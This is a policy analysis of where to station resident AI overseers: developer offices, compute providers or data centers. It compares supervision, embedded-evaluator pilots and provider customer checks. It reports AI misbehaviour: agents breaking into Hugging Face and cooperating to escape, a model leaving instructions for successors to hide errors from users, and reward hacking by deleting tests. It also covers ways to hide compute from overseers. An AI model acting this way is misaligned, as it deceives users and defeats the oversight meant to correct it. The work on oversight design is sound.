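# Where to Place Resident AI Oversight: Data Centers, Developers' Offices, or Both

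## Where frontier models are trained and who controls each layer

Resident oversight means stationing an outside official or evaluator continuously at one company or site, whereas ordinary inspection sends a team for occasional visits. In artificial intelligence (AI), it applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and to their developers, the companies that design and train them and decide how people may use them. Developers work in offices, but the machines that train and run their models are in data centers, often in another state and sometimes in another country. Many of those machines belong to a different company, a compute provider, which supplies computing power to customers or to its own AI division. Anyone posting a resident overseer must therefore decide whether to place that person with the developer, the compute provider, or both.

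Nuclear regulators hardly face the question of where to place resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assigns them to every operating nuclear power plant, with an office on site. The hazard is the reactor, which doesn't move. The operators who can shut it down work in a control room a short walk away, and the instrument readings and maintenance records are close by. The company that holds the operating licence runs the plant. Its headquarters may well be in another city, so the comparison with AI is slightly imperfect. But the licence still ties one company to one plant, and an inspector can reach most of what the regulator cares about on foot.

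Frontier AI is spread across several sites and companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has its headquarters in San Francisco. *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, an entry in a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements, describes a very large site in Indiana where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, Anthropic also shares a site in Memphis, Tennessee, with the site's owner, SpaceXAI, a competitor that develops the Grok models. The trained model is a file of numbers that staff can copy between sites. The harms people fear from it, such as help with a cyberattack or an action nobody asked for, depend far more on those numbers and the tools connected to the model than on any building. In the United States, no operating licence makes a single company answerable for the whole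 arrangement.

### Clusters, training and inference

A cluster is a set of computers in a data center, linked closely enough to work together on one task. Most of the computing is done by AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic that AI models need. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 such systems, described the largest as having over 100,000 chips, costing billions of dollars in hardware and using as much power as a medium-sized city. That chip count is already out of date, since the head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that the company was running about 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips in Indiana.

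A training run is one long computation on a cluster. The software feeds the model text and other data and, after each batch, adjusts billions of internal numbers (the weights) to improve the model's predictions. The largest runs take weeks or months. Post-training is further training after that first large run. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program. An automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, for paying customers or for the developer's own staff. The categories overlap because a model produces its attempts in reinforcement learning through inference.

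Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing went to research and experiments, and less to final training runs. An overseer assigned to watch only the final run would therefore miss most of the computing.

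A data center does not necessarily correspond to one cluster or one model. Epoch AI's *Data centers* counts a group of nearby buildings (usually within about 10 km) as one data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator, even if no network connects them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that such a site can run many separate computing tasks at once, or its owner can divide it among several users. Developers can also spread one model's training over several sites.

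### From the land to the model

Control of a site is divided into three roles: one party owns the land and building, another owns the chips and sells their use, and a tenant decides what the chips compute. At some sites, one company holds all three roles. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, the first site in a $500 billion data center program for OpenAI, different companies hold them.

Four companies have a role in the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Lancium owns the land and the electrical infrastructure, according to Data Center Observer, an online directory that is not a strong source. Crusoe, a data center company, developed the campus. Oladimeji (2025), in *Crusoe's Abilene Data Center Campus id Officially Live*, reported that Oracle's cloud division was using the first two buildings for OpenAI when they opened in September 2025. CNBC's *OpenAI's first data center in $500B Stargate project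 is open in Texas* (2025) reported that Oracle leases the data center. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips but not the operator of the facility, and OpenAI as the user.

The contracts are mostly private, so this section can give only the general pattern of control. The building operator controls the doors, the cooling and the power feed. The compute provider controls the machines, the network between them and the customer's account. The tenant chooses the code, the data and the model, decides when a run starts and ends, and is the only one of the three that needs to know what the work is. Any of them could in principle halt the work, though the building operator has the crudest means of doing so.

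Some layers are harder to identify. The company that rents out computing power need not own it. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft acquires some of its capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers, so a developer's cloud provider may itself be renting. Chip ownership also varies within one program. According to the 2025 announcements that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* relies on, SoftBank is due to own the hardware at two of the US Stargate sites and Oracle at the rest. Next to the Stargate site in Abilene, Microsoft has arranged with Crusoe to lease the plots for six further buildings that OpenAI and Oracle gave up, according to Lockwood's *AI datacenters*. An inspector given access to "Abilene" would therefore need to know which buildings that access covers.

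Colossus 2 raises a different difficulty because its owner competes with a customer. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX, trains its own models there and also hosts Anthropic. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Cursor, which makes programming tools, ran reinforcement learning for its Composer model on the same cluster before SpaceX agreed to buy the company, and Reflection AI, which builds openly released models, signed up in June 2026. An overseer placed with SpaceXAI as compute provider would therefore be close to a rival developer's workloads, and Anthropic would have good reason to ask what that overseer could see and whom they would tell.

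The company using a data center can also change. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the capacity of the older site nearby, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reported that Anthropic uses it for inference. An inspector posted there at the start of the year would have been watching xAI's work at first and Anthropic's by the summer.

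Meta comes closest to the nuclear pattern, since it owns and uses the chips at its Prometheus site in Ohio. But Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes the site as a mix of weatherproof tents, ordinary data center buildings and colocation facilities, where companies rent space for their own machines. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* also lists Meta as owner and user of the chips at the company's next large site, in Louisiana, though Epoch expects Meta and outside partners to jointly own some of the site's computing power.

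### Five sites and how firm the numbers are

Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) expresses computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. A site's total in this unit is the number of 8-bit operations its chips can perform per second, divided by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵. For New Carlisle, Epoch estimates 1.62 × 10²¹ operations per second, or about 818,000 H100-equivalents. IT power, the other common measure, is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone, without cooling.

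The sizes below are from Epoch's ranking as it stood at the end of November 2026. All of them are estimates.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power | H100-equivalents | Owner and users as of | Basis of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | August 2026 | Estimate; company filings support the earlier phases |
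| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | October 2026 | Estimate; Epoch infers most opening dates from images |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | November 2026 | Oracle confirmed six of eight buildings; Epoch estimates the rest |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | October 2026 | Estimate; Epoch's own October entry had 471 MW |
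| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | June 2026 | Estimate |

Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but its estimate for New Carlisle may fall outside that range. Epoch counts all 18 completed buildings as running, the last two on the assumption that a building starts operating some months after its roof is finished. Baxtel, a trade directory, reports in *Amazon*, its entry for the southern half of the campus, that in November 2026 Amazon expected eight of the nine buildings there to start within weeks and the ninth in early 2027. For the northern half, Baxtel reports that Amazon confirmed seven buildings in operation, with two to follow in 2027. If that is right, only seven buildings were running in November. Epoch's log lists the first seven at 398 MW and 300,000 H100-equivalents, well under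 half the figures in the table. Baxtel's account is second-hand, but it traces back to Amazon, which owns the machines.

When placing an overseer, knowing which developers use a data center matters more than knowing its size, but public information about this is limited. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's working AI computing power, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%, and says that the arrangement between a developer and a provider at a given site is often secret. A regulator could not look up where a particular model was trained and would have to get that information from the developer.

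### Who uses the computing power and who owns it

Epoch's September 2026 estimates go at the same problem from the developers' side. They describe December 2025 and cover research, training and inference together.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Nearly all rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
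| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Nearly all rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly Meta, its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly SpaceX, its parent company |

The quality of the evidence varies considerably from row to row. OpenAI has published its own power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists a memo about Anthropic, written by OpenAI for its investors, as the main input for the Anthropic figure. The DeepMind figure depends on a guess that the lab gets roughly between a third and two-thirds of Google's AI computing. The documentation gives 635,000 for SpaceXAI, slightly above the announced figure. All five figures are also a year old. OpenAI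 planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026, and Anthropic has since added SpaceX and CoreWeave as suppliers.

The ownership column is more reliable, and it matters more here. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users, own almost none of their machines, so for them, choosing between the developer and the compute provider means choosing between different companies with different interests, linked by a contract. At Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, it mostly means choosing between departments, although Google and SpaceX also rent capacity to outside developers, and Google has agreed to rent chips from SpaceX.

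Some inference may not be controlled from the developer's office. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own clouds, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. Epoch notes that the developer may lack operational control over the machines that serve these customers, and estimates that this inference accounts for roughly 10% of Anthropic's total computing power. Microsoft's use of OpenAI models may add computing power equal to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

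The providers do much besides frontier AI. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world total at the end of 2025. An overseer at a large provider would have few companies to cover but a lot of irrelevant computing to sort through.

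### Three places to sit

In the developer's offices, people decide to start a training run, pick the tasks for post-training, read the test results and approve a release. The code, the evaluations and the internal arguments about them are also there. An overseer in the offices can ask someone why a decision went the way it did, but cannot inspect the chips.

A compute provider's operations offices house the staff who allocate machines to customers, watch for faults and manage accounts. These offices need not be near any data center. A hyperscaler (a very large provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle) can manage many data centers from a handful of offices. An overseer there could follow several developers at once, but only through the computing capacity they reserve and use as customers.

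The equipment is at the physical site, along with technicians, electricians and guards. Anyone who wants to count chips, trace a cable or read a power meter without relying on a company's report has to go there. The people who decide what the machines compute are usually somewhere else, and in a few cases they are in another country. For example, Epoch AI lists a planned Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates where G42, an Emirati company, will own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

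The need to read cluster logs does not determine where overseers should be placed. The machines and their control software write these logs automatically, recording details such as which account started a job, how many chips it used, when it ended and what failed. Some logs belong to the provider and some to the tenant, and both can send them over a network to any office. An overseer with the right permissions could read them in San Francisco, at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle or at a desk in Indiana, while one without permissions would see only hardware, even standing next to the machines.

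## The case for placing overseers with the developer

If logs can be sent to any office, an overseer's legal rights matter more than where the overseer works. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes supervision, a form of regulation that developed in banking. Under supervision, public servants can obtain non-public information from a company without opening a formal investigation, and they have discretion over how to respond. A bank supervisor can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at any level, review a new product before it goes on sale and require changes. Wills wants governments to have similar powers over AI developers.

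In Wills's scheme, a law would forbid certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information about anything that worried them and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills also expects them to learn of capabilities a developer has not announced and to track how it uses its own models.

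The discretion that supervision gives officials is contentious. Wills accepts that they may use it arbitrarily or go easy on an industry that pays far better than government, and that companies may not know in advance how to comply. In the abstract of his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), he therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would achieve the aim, the aim outweighs the risk of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. Because detailed rules would soon be out of date and he regarded the most serious risks as still speculative, he preferred officials who watch and learn to rigid rules written early. The risks look less speculative after the incidents of summer 2026, which probably strengthens his case for early warning and weakens his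 case for holding off on rules.

Supervisors' discretion also makes a regime harder to game. A company that knows exactly which figures it must report can improve them without becoming safer. It can't prepare as easily for a supervisor who may ask about anything at any time. Continuous attention also helps, because examinations tied to product releases leave long gaps, and a developer can use a powerful model internally well before releasing it.

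None of this requires stationing overseers permanently at the company. Most of what an AI supervisor would read is digital, so the work resembles bank supervision more than nuclear inspection, and whether to station supervisors on site is an operational choice. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency tends to station examiners at large banks, while British regulators tend not to. However, supervisors who want to study a model's weights should probably do so at the developer's offices, because a second copy held by the regulator would give thieves another target.

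### Overseeing the organization

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also wants overseers in the developer's offices, but he would send different people. In *Send Them In* (2026), he argues that questions about the safety of frontier AI don't divide neatly into questions about particular models or products. He thinks many of the worst risks come from decisions inside the company about how to set up a training run or a reinforcement learning environment (a practice task and the rule for scoring the model's attempts). By the time a finished model reaches an outside tester, it may be too late to intervene. He would therefore put a few outsiders permanently in the company's internal Slack chat, with access to logs and the right to request conversations with executives.

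Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign letter about OpenAI's governance, uses the July 2026 incident to make much the same point. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The letter lists the decisions that employees made: what tests to run on a model whose abilities nobody yet knew, how closely to watch it, how to respond once they learned that agents were working together to break out, and how soon to restart training and testing. The letter is advocacy, but the list is a fair guide to what an overseer of the organization would need to follow. Staff would have made those decisions in meetings and messages, wherever the machines were.

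Wills and Leicht disagree about who should do this work. Wills relies on public servants with statutory powers. Leicht would use independent evaluation organizations with government backing, because he thinks the US government lacks the expertise and its agencies are still fighting over who handles AI. Evaluators also know the developers' staff and habits, and he considers sending them less intrusive than putting officials inside private companies. The evaluators would have almost no authority of their own, so if something looked wrong, they would call someone in government who could act. Leicht would begin with a request from the White House, since he doubts that Congress will legislate soon.

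Leicht's version could start faster, but it depends heavily on the officials who take the evaluators' calls. He concedes that a reader who distrusts the administration will like it less than a proper legal framework, and that evaluators may become too friendly with their hosts. He expects a government mandate to reduce that danger because evaluators would no longer depend on the developer's invitation, though he considers social capture an open problem in the long run. That seems right, because a mandate changes who can dismiss an evaluator, but the evaluator still socializes with the people under review.

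### What only the developer can show

The practical argument for placing overseers in the developer's offices is that much of the relevant evidence has no useful equivalent elsewhere. The plans for a training run and the reasons for choosing a reinforcement learning environment are found in documents, messages and disagreements among staff. The environment's code matters too. A badly designed scoring rule can reward cheating, for example by giving a model full marks for repairing a program when the model only deleted the test that the program failed. Someone reading the code could spot this flaw, but someone monitoring the chips in a data center would struggle to, because the chips would run the flawed version and a sound one in much the same way.

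Checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training, may sit on a provider's disks, but an outsider needs the developer to explain which run produced them and to supply the tools for querying them. Evaluation results and reasoning traces (the text a model generates while working through a task) raise the same problem. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (2026), OpenAI found that during training, its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users. An overseer would have to read the model's output during training to find those instructions, because meters and chip counts would not reveal them.

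Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) extends the argument to timing. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues that some of the most serious risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. The model might run copies of itself without permission or corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on procedures around the model, such as whether the company monitors every internal use and what staff do after an alert. An evaluator can't assess those procedures by testing the model alone, and has to see them and question the people who run them.

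Apollo sells evaluation services and would gain from wider demand for them. Its argument still holds up fairly well, because OpenAI concedes most of the facts behind it. In an announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), OpenAI lists what its outside assessors may need: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and conversations with the researchers and engineers responsible. A provider either doesn't have or couldn't interpret without help nearly everything on that list.

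### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

Developers have begun to try a weaker version of this idea by agreeing to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer by agreement and without a regulator's legal powers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit such evaluators to the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and leading AI executives signed later that month, also called for independent evaluation but did not specify how evaluators should work.

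Amodei said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters reported in October, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to have approval over the full text.

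Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When it named Faculty in September, Anthropic said it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report, so the announcement left interviews and redaction unsettled. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, Anthropic's approval right would apply to it.

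OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly subvert their developers' intentions. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how they misbehave, will look for misaligned behavior (behavior that departs from what the developer intended). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for such behavior. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

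The terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), and the passages of OpenAI's announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced on his Substack, thezvi. Some details come from press reports.

| Assessor | Team and duration | What it may open | Whom it may interview | Publication and redaction |
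|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints; relevant code and data; reinforcement learning runs with reasoning traces and rewards; monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
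| METR | Unclear | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Under OpenAI's general terms, assessors publish after it redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Team size unclear; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with reasoning traces; selected tests; past transcripts; safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
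| Goodfire | Unclear | Model internals, for monitoring and debugging training runs | Unclear; its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Publishes some findings as the work proceeds |

This is more access than outside testers usually had before. Transluce can request more during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI declined. It accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. Goodfire's independence is more open to question. Mowshowitz, citing a report in The Information, writes that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

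Under Apollo's rule on interviews, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but perhaps not what. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, adds that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, they must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could easily discourage the employees an overseer would most want to hear from.

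Since November, people have disputed whether any of this amounts to the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem to be able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. METR had argued in October that independent experiments would ideally be run with the same access to code and infrastructure that an employee doing similar work has. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

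Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside OpenAI. The company had fired three safety researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. He writes that the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, Mowshowitz suggests they could make remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

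OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. OpenAI and Transluce intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. Mowshowitz himself thinks the pilots are worth having, and it would be unfair to judge a first phase as a finished system. But he observes that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Wills and Leicht wanted overseers above all to watch how the organization behaves. The pilots mostly examine models, tests and monitoring, so even a successful result would provide little evidence about whether organizational oversight works.

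Little had been settled by early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. The article may describe the November terms rather than a new restriction, and EconoTimes is a minor outlet. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI development around the same time, with five elements he wants in legislation.

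### Who controls the overseer's view

The main objection to placing overseers with the developer is that the developer decides what they see. It could also hide a training run from them by not declaring some of its computing power. The November terms strongly support this objection. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, chooses whom Apollo may interview and can refuse requests for more material. An assessor who wants to be invited back also has some reason to soften their criticism. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside.

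Supporters can reply that these are weaknesses of a voluntary contract. Under Wills's scheme, a supervisor could interview employees at all levels, read internal documents and attend meetings without waiting for the developer to approve a list. Moving the overseer to a data center would fix none of these weaknesses. The building operator in Texas has no access to OpenAI's Slack, and the engineers who designed the reinforcement learning environment probably don't work there. A compute provider that admitted evaluators by contract could restrict them in much the same way. In either location, an overseer would need legal powers to demand what the host would rather not show.

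The remedy has limits. A developer employs far more people than any supervisor could, so supervisors would still rely on the company to sort and summarize much of its material. Managers can also always talk privately in person. METR's investigators had to use AI agents for much of the reading in their investigation of the July incident, though they rated the agents as markedly less reliable than human researchers. Legal powers might not give the public more information, either. Bank supervisors commonly promise confidentiality in exchange for cooperation, so a government supervisor could see much more than Apollo does and publish less. Someone who mainly wants public reports might reasonably prefer an evaluator with weaker access and a firm right to publish.

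The other half of the objection, undeclared computing power, remains. METR's assignment to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date shows the difficulty on a small scale. To confirm that no larger run exists, METR would need a complete list of runs and the computing power each one used, and OpenAI would have to supply that list. A supervisor with legal powers could also demand contracts, invoices and account records, and threaten penalties for false answers. That would catch careless omissions and deter many deliberate ones. But every document would still come from the company under examination, and a supervisor can't easily request records for a cluster it doesn't know about.

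Wills's scheme is vulnerable to this problem from the start. If the duty to accept supervision begins at a threshold of computing power, a developer that understates its use might never be supervised. Some advocates of inspectors inside AI companies would therefore rely on outside evidence, comparing what developers declare with chip makers' production and sales records.

Undeclared computing is probably easier to detect at OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their machines, because their suppliers have their own records of what they provided. At Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, much of that record belongs to the same corporate group. Public estimates are too imprecise to replace these records. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is so wide that an undeclared cluster of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents could go unnoticed within it.

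## The case for placing overseers at the data center

A supervisor who suspects a developer of hiding a cluster needs a record that the developer didn't write. The compute provider keeps one for billing. It shows which account reserved the chips, how many it reserved and for how long, even if the developer left the training run out of its report to the government.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its case on computing hardware being harder to obscure than the results companies report. The paper notes that governments learn about frontier AI largely from the companies' own reports, and that the companies have growing reasons to obscure the results. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, along with the buildings, power and cooling needed to run them. An inspector can count the chips and the hours they run, and whoever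 controls the chips can cut off a customer's access. Very few companies can supply computing power on this scale, far fewer than the number of banks that already check their customers for signs of money laundering. A large provider also tends to serve several developers, so a government could learn about all of them from one company.

A compute provider can use simple arithmetic to estimate the most computation a customer could have done. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that providers charge by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Running constantly at top speed, the chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations. The true figure would be lower because no cluster runs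 at top speed for a month. But a regulator can use this upper limit to tell whether the customer could have crossed a legal threshold, and the provider can calculate it without opening the customer's code.

Provider records also cover companies that no supervisor has heard of. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that AI developers could escape an inspection regime by doing the work in an organization that hasn't registered as a developer. An overseer in OpenAI's offices would not notice this, but the new organization would still need chips. Egan and Heim therefore think a list of the heaviest users of computing power could help the government find out who is doing frontier work. They also consider the possibility that a customer is an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and acquires computing power to copy itself. They want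 providers to confirm that a legal entity stands behind each large account.

A provider can also act on what it finds. Egan and Heim note that a provider can suspend a customer's access to rented chips at any moment, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

### Who would do the looking

Proposals for oversight at the data center differ in who would do the overseeing. Egan, Heim and their coauthors would have the provider check its customers. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposed that a regulator license the data center's operator. Wasil and colleagues would send outside inspectors into the building, as would Scher and Thiergart in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Of these three arrangements, only site inspection necessarily puts an outsider near the machines.

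| Design | Who looks | What they produce | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks (Egan and Heim; Heim and colleagues) | The provider's own staff | Verified identities, usage records, warnings about particular customers | The government, routinely for some customers and on legal demand for others |
| Licensed data center (Microsoft) | A regulator checks the operator, and the operator checks its users | Evidence that the operator meets security and safety conditions; possibly reports of large training runs | The regulator |
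| Site inspection (Wasil and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart) | National or international inspectors | Chip counts, camera footage, findings from logs and hardware checks | The inspecting body and, under a treaty, the governments that signed it |

### The provider checks its customers

Egan and Heim wrote their proposal partly to close a gap in US export controls. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the most advanced chips could still rent them through the cloud, and US providers had no duty to verify who was renting. Under the scheme, which the Commerce Department would run, the US government would set a threshold of total operations, high enough to exclude ordinary customers, and revise it as training methods improved. Providers would identify customers above the threshold, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government.

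Heim and colleagues, a group that includes Egan, give the provider four roles:

- As securer, the provider protects the developer's weights, algorithms and data from theft. Large providers already do this well enough to stop opportunistic thieves, though probably not expert attackers with money and patience.
- As record keeper, it stores data on who used how much computing power. Often it would keep this data to itself until the law required disclosure, for example when investigators wanted to trace who trained a model that had caused harm.
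- As verifier, it actively compares what a customer has declared with how that customer uses the machines. Spot checks might be enough for less risky work, with continuous monitoring for the rest.
- As enforcer, it can withhold chips, slow a job down or close an account.

Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a set size. A developer tells its provider that it will use a large cluster to train several small models, all below the limit. The provider monitors the pattern of use and, if it looks more like one big run, asks for an explanation. If the explanation doesn't fit the usage, the provider refers the case to the regulator, which can investigate the developer. The law could also forbid the provider to start a very large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

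Heim and colleagues think providers could probably recognize large training and inference jobs from data they already collect. But they think providers would have to look at the customer's code or data to confirm which data went into a model, or to block one particular model. A developer could also split its work among several providers so that each saw only part of it. Providers would therefore have to report in a standard form, and someone would have to be able to combine the reports.

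No outsider enters the data center in this design. Heim and colleagues say they are more interested in the legal entity that owns and operates data centers than in the physical locations. If a government wanted to add a resident overseer, it would make sense to seat that person with the provider's compliance staff, in an operations office that might be far from the chips.

They also offer their scheme as a complement to rules on developers, and the notification example shows why. If no law makes developers declare their large runs, the provider has usage figures but no declarations to compare them with. It is therefore a misreading to cite this work as a reason not to regulate developers.

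### A regulator licenses the data center

Microsoft published its blueprint in May 2023, when it was already OpenAI's main supplier of computing power. It used its own arrangement with OpenAI as an example. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco had developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft built for them just west of Des Moines, Iowa. Microsoft wanted a new regulator to license the most capable models, and argued that the regulator could enforce those licences effectively only if it also licensed data center operators. Developers would have to use licensed data centers, although they could build their own if those met the standard.

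To get a licence, an operator would have to meet requirements on cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and perhaps on export controls. Its continuing duties would include exchanging information about threats with developers and the regulator and, for sensitive uses, checking who was using a model. Microsoft suggested that operators might also report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. Egan and Heim credit Microsoft with proposing customer checks before they did. For AI that controls infrastructure such as a power grid, the operator would also need its own way to intervene in case the application's safeguards failed.

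A licence gives the regulator more leverage over the provider than a reporting duty does. A provider might risk a fine to ignore a valuable customer's undeclared run, but it would probably be more reluctant to risk losing the right to host frontier models. Microsoft listed the conditions for operators but did not describe how the regulator would check them. Its proposal is compatible with document reviews, occasional visits or a resident inspector.

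The obvious worry was that Microsoft would be writing rules for a market it already led. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) predicted controversy over the plan and mentioned fears of regulatory capture, in which large corporations shape the rules meant to restrain them. Microsoft had tried to preempt this objection by saying that licensed operators needn't be hyperscalers. Even so, a small cloud company would find the security requirements harder to meet than Microsoft would.

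Microsoft has since changed its emphasis. In September 2023, it still supported a licensing regime under an independent oversight body (Microsoft, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*). By May 2025, its president, Brad Smith, was preparing to ask senators for faster energy permits and more government data for AI training (Reuters, *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI*, 2025). Hersey's *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do* (2026) reports Smith's view that AI companies don't need laws to behave well in areas such as child safety.

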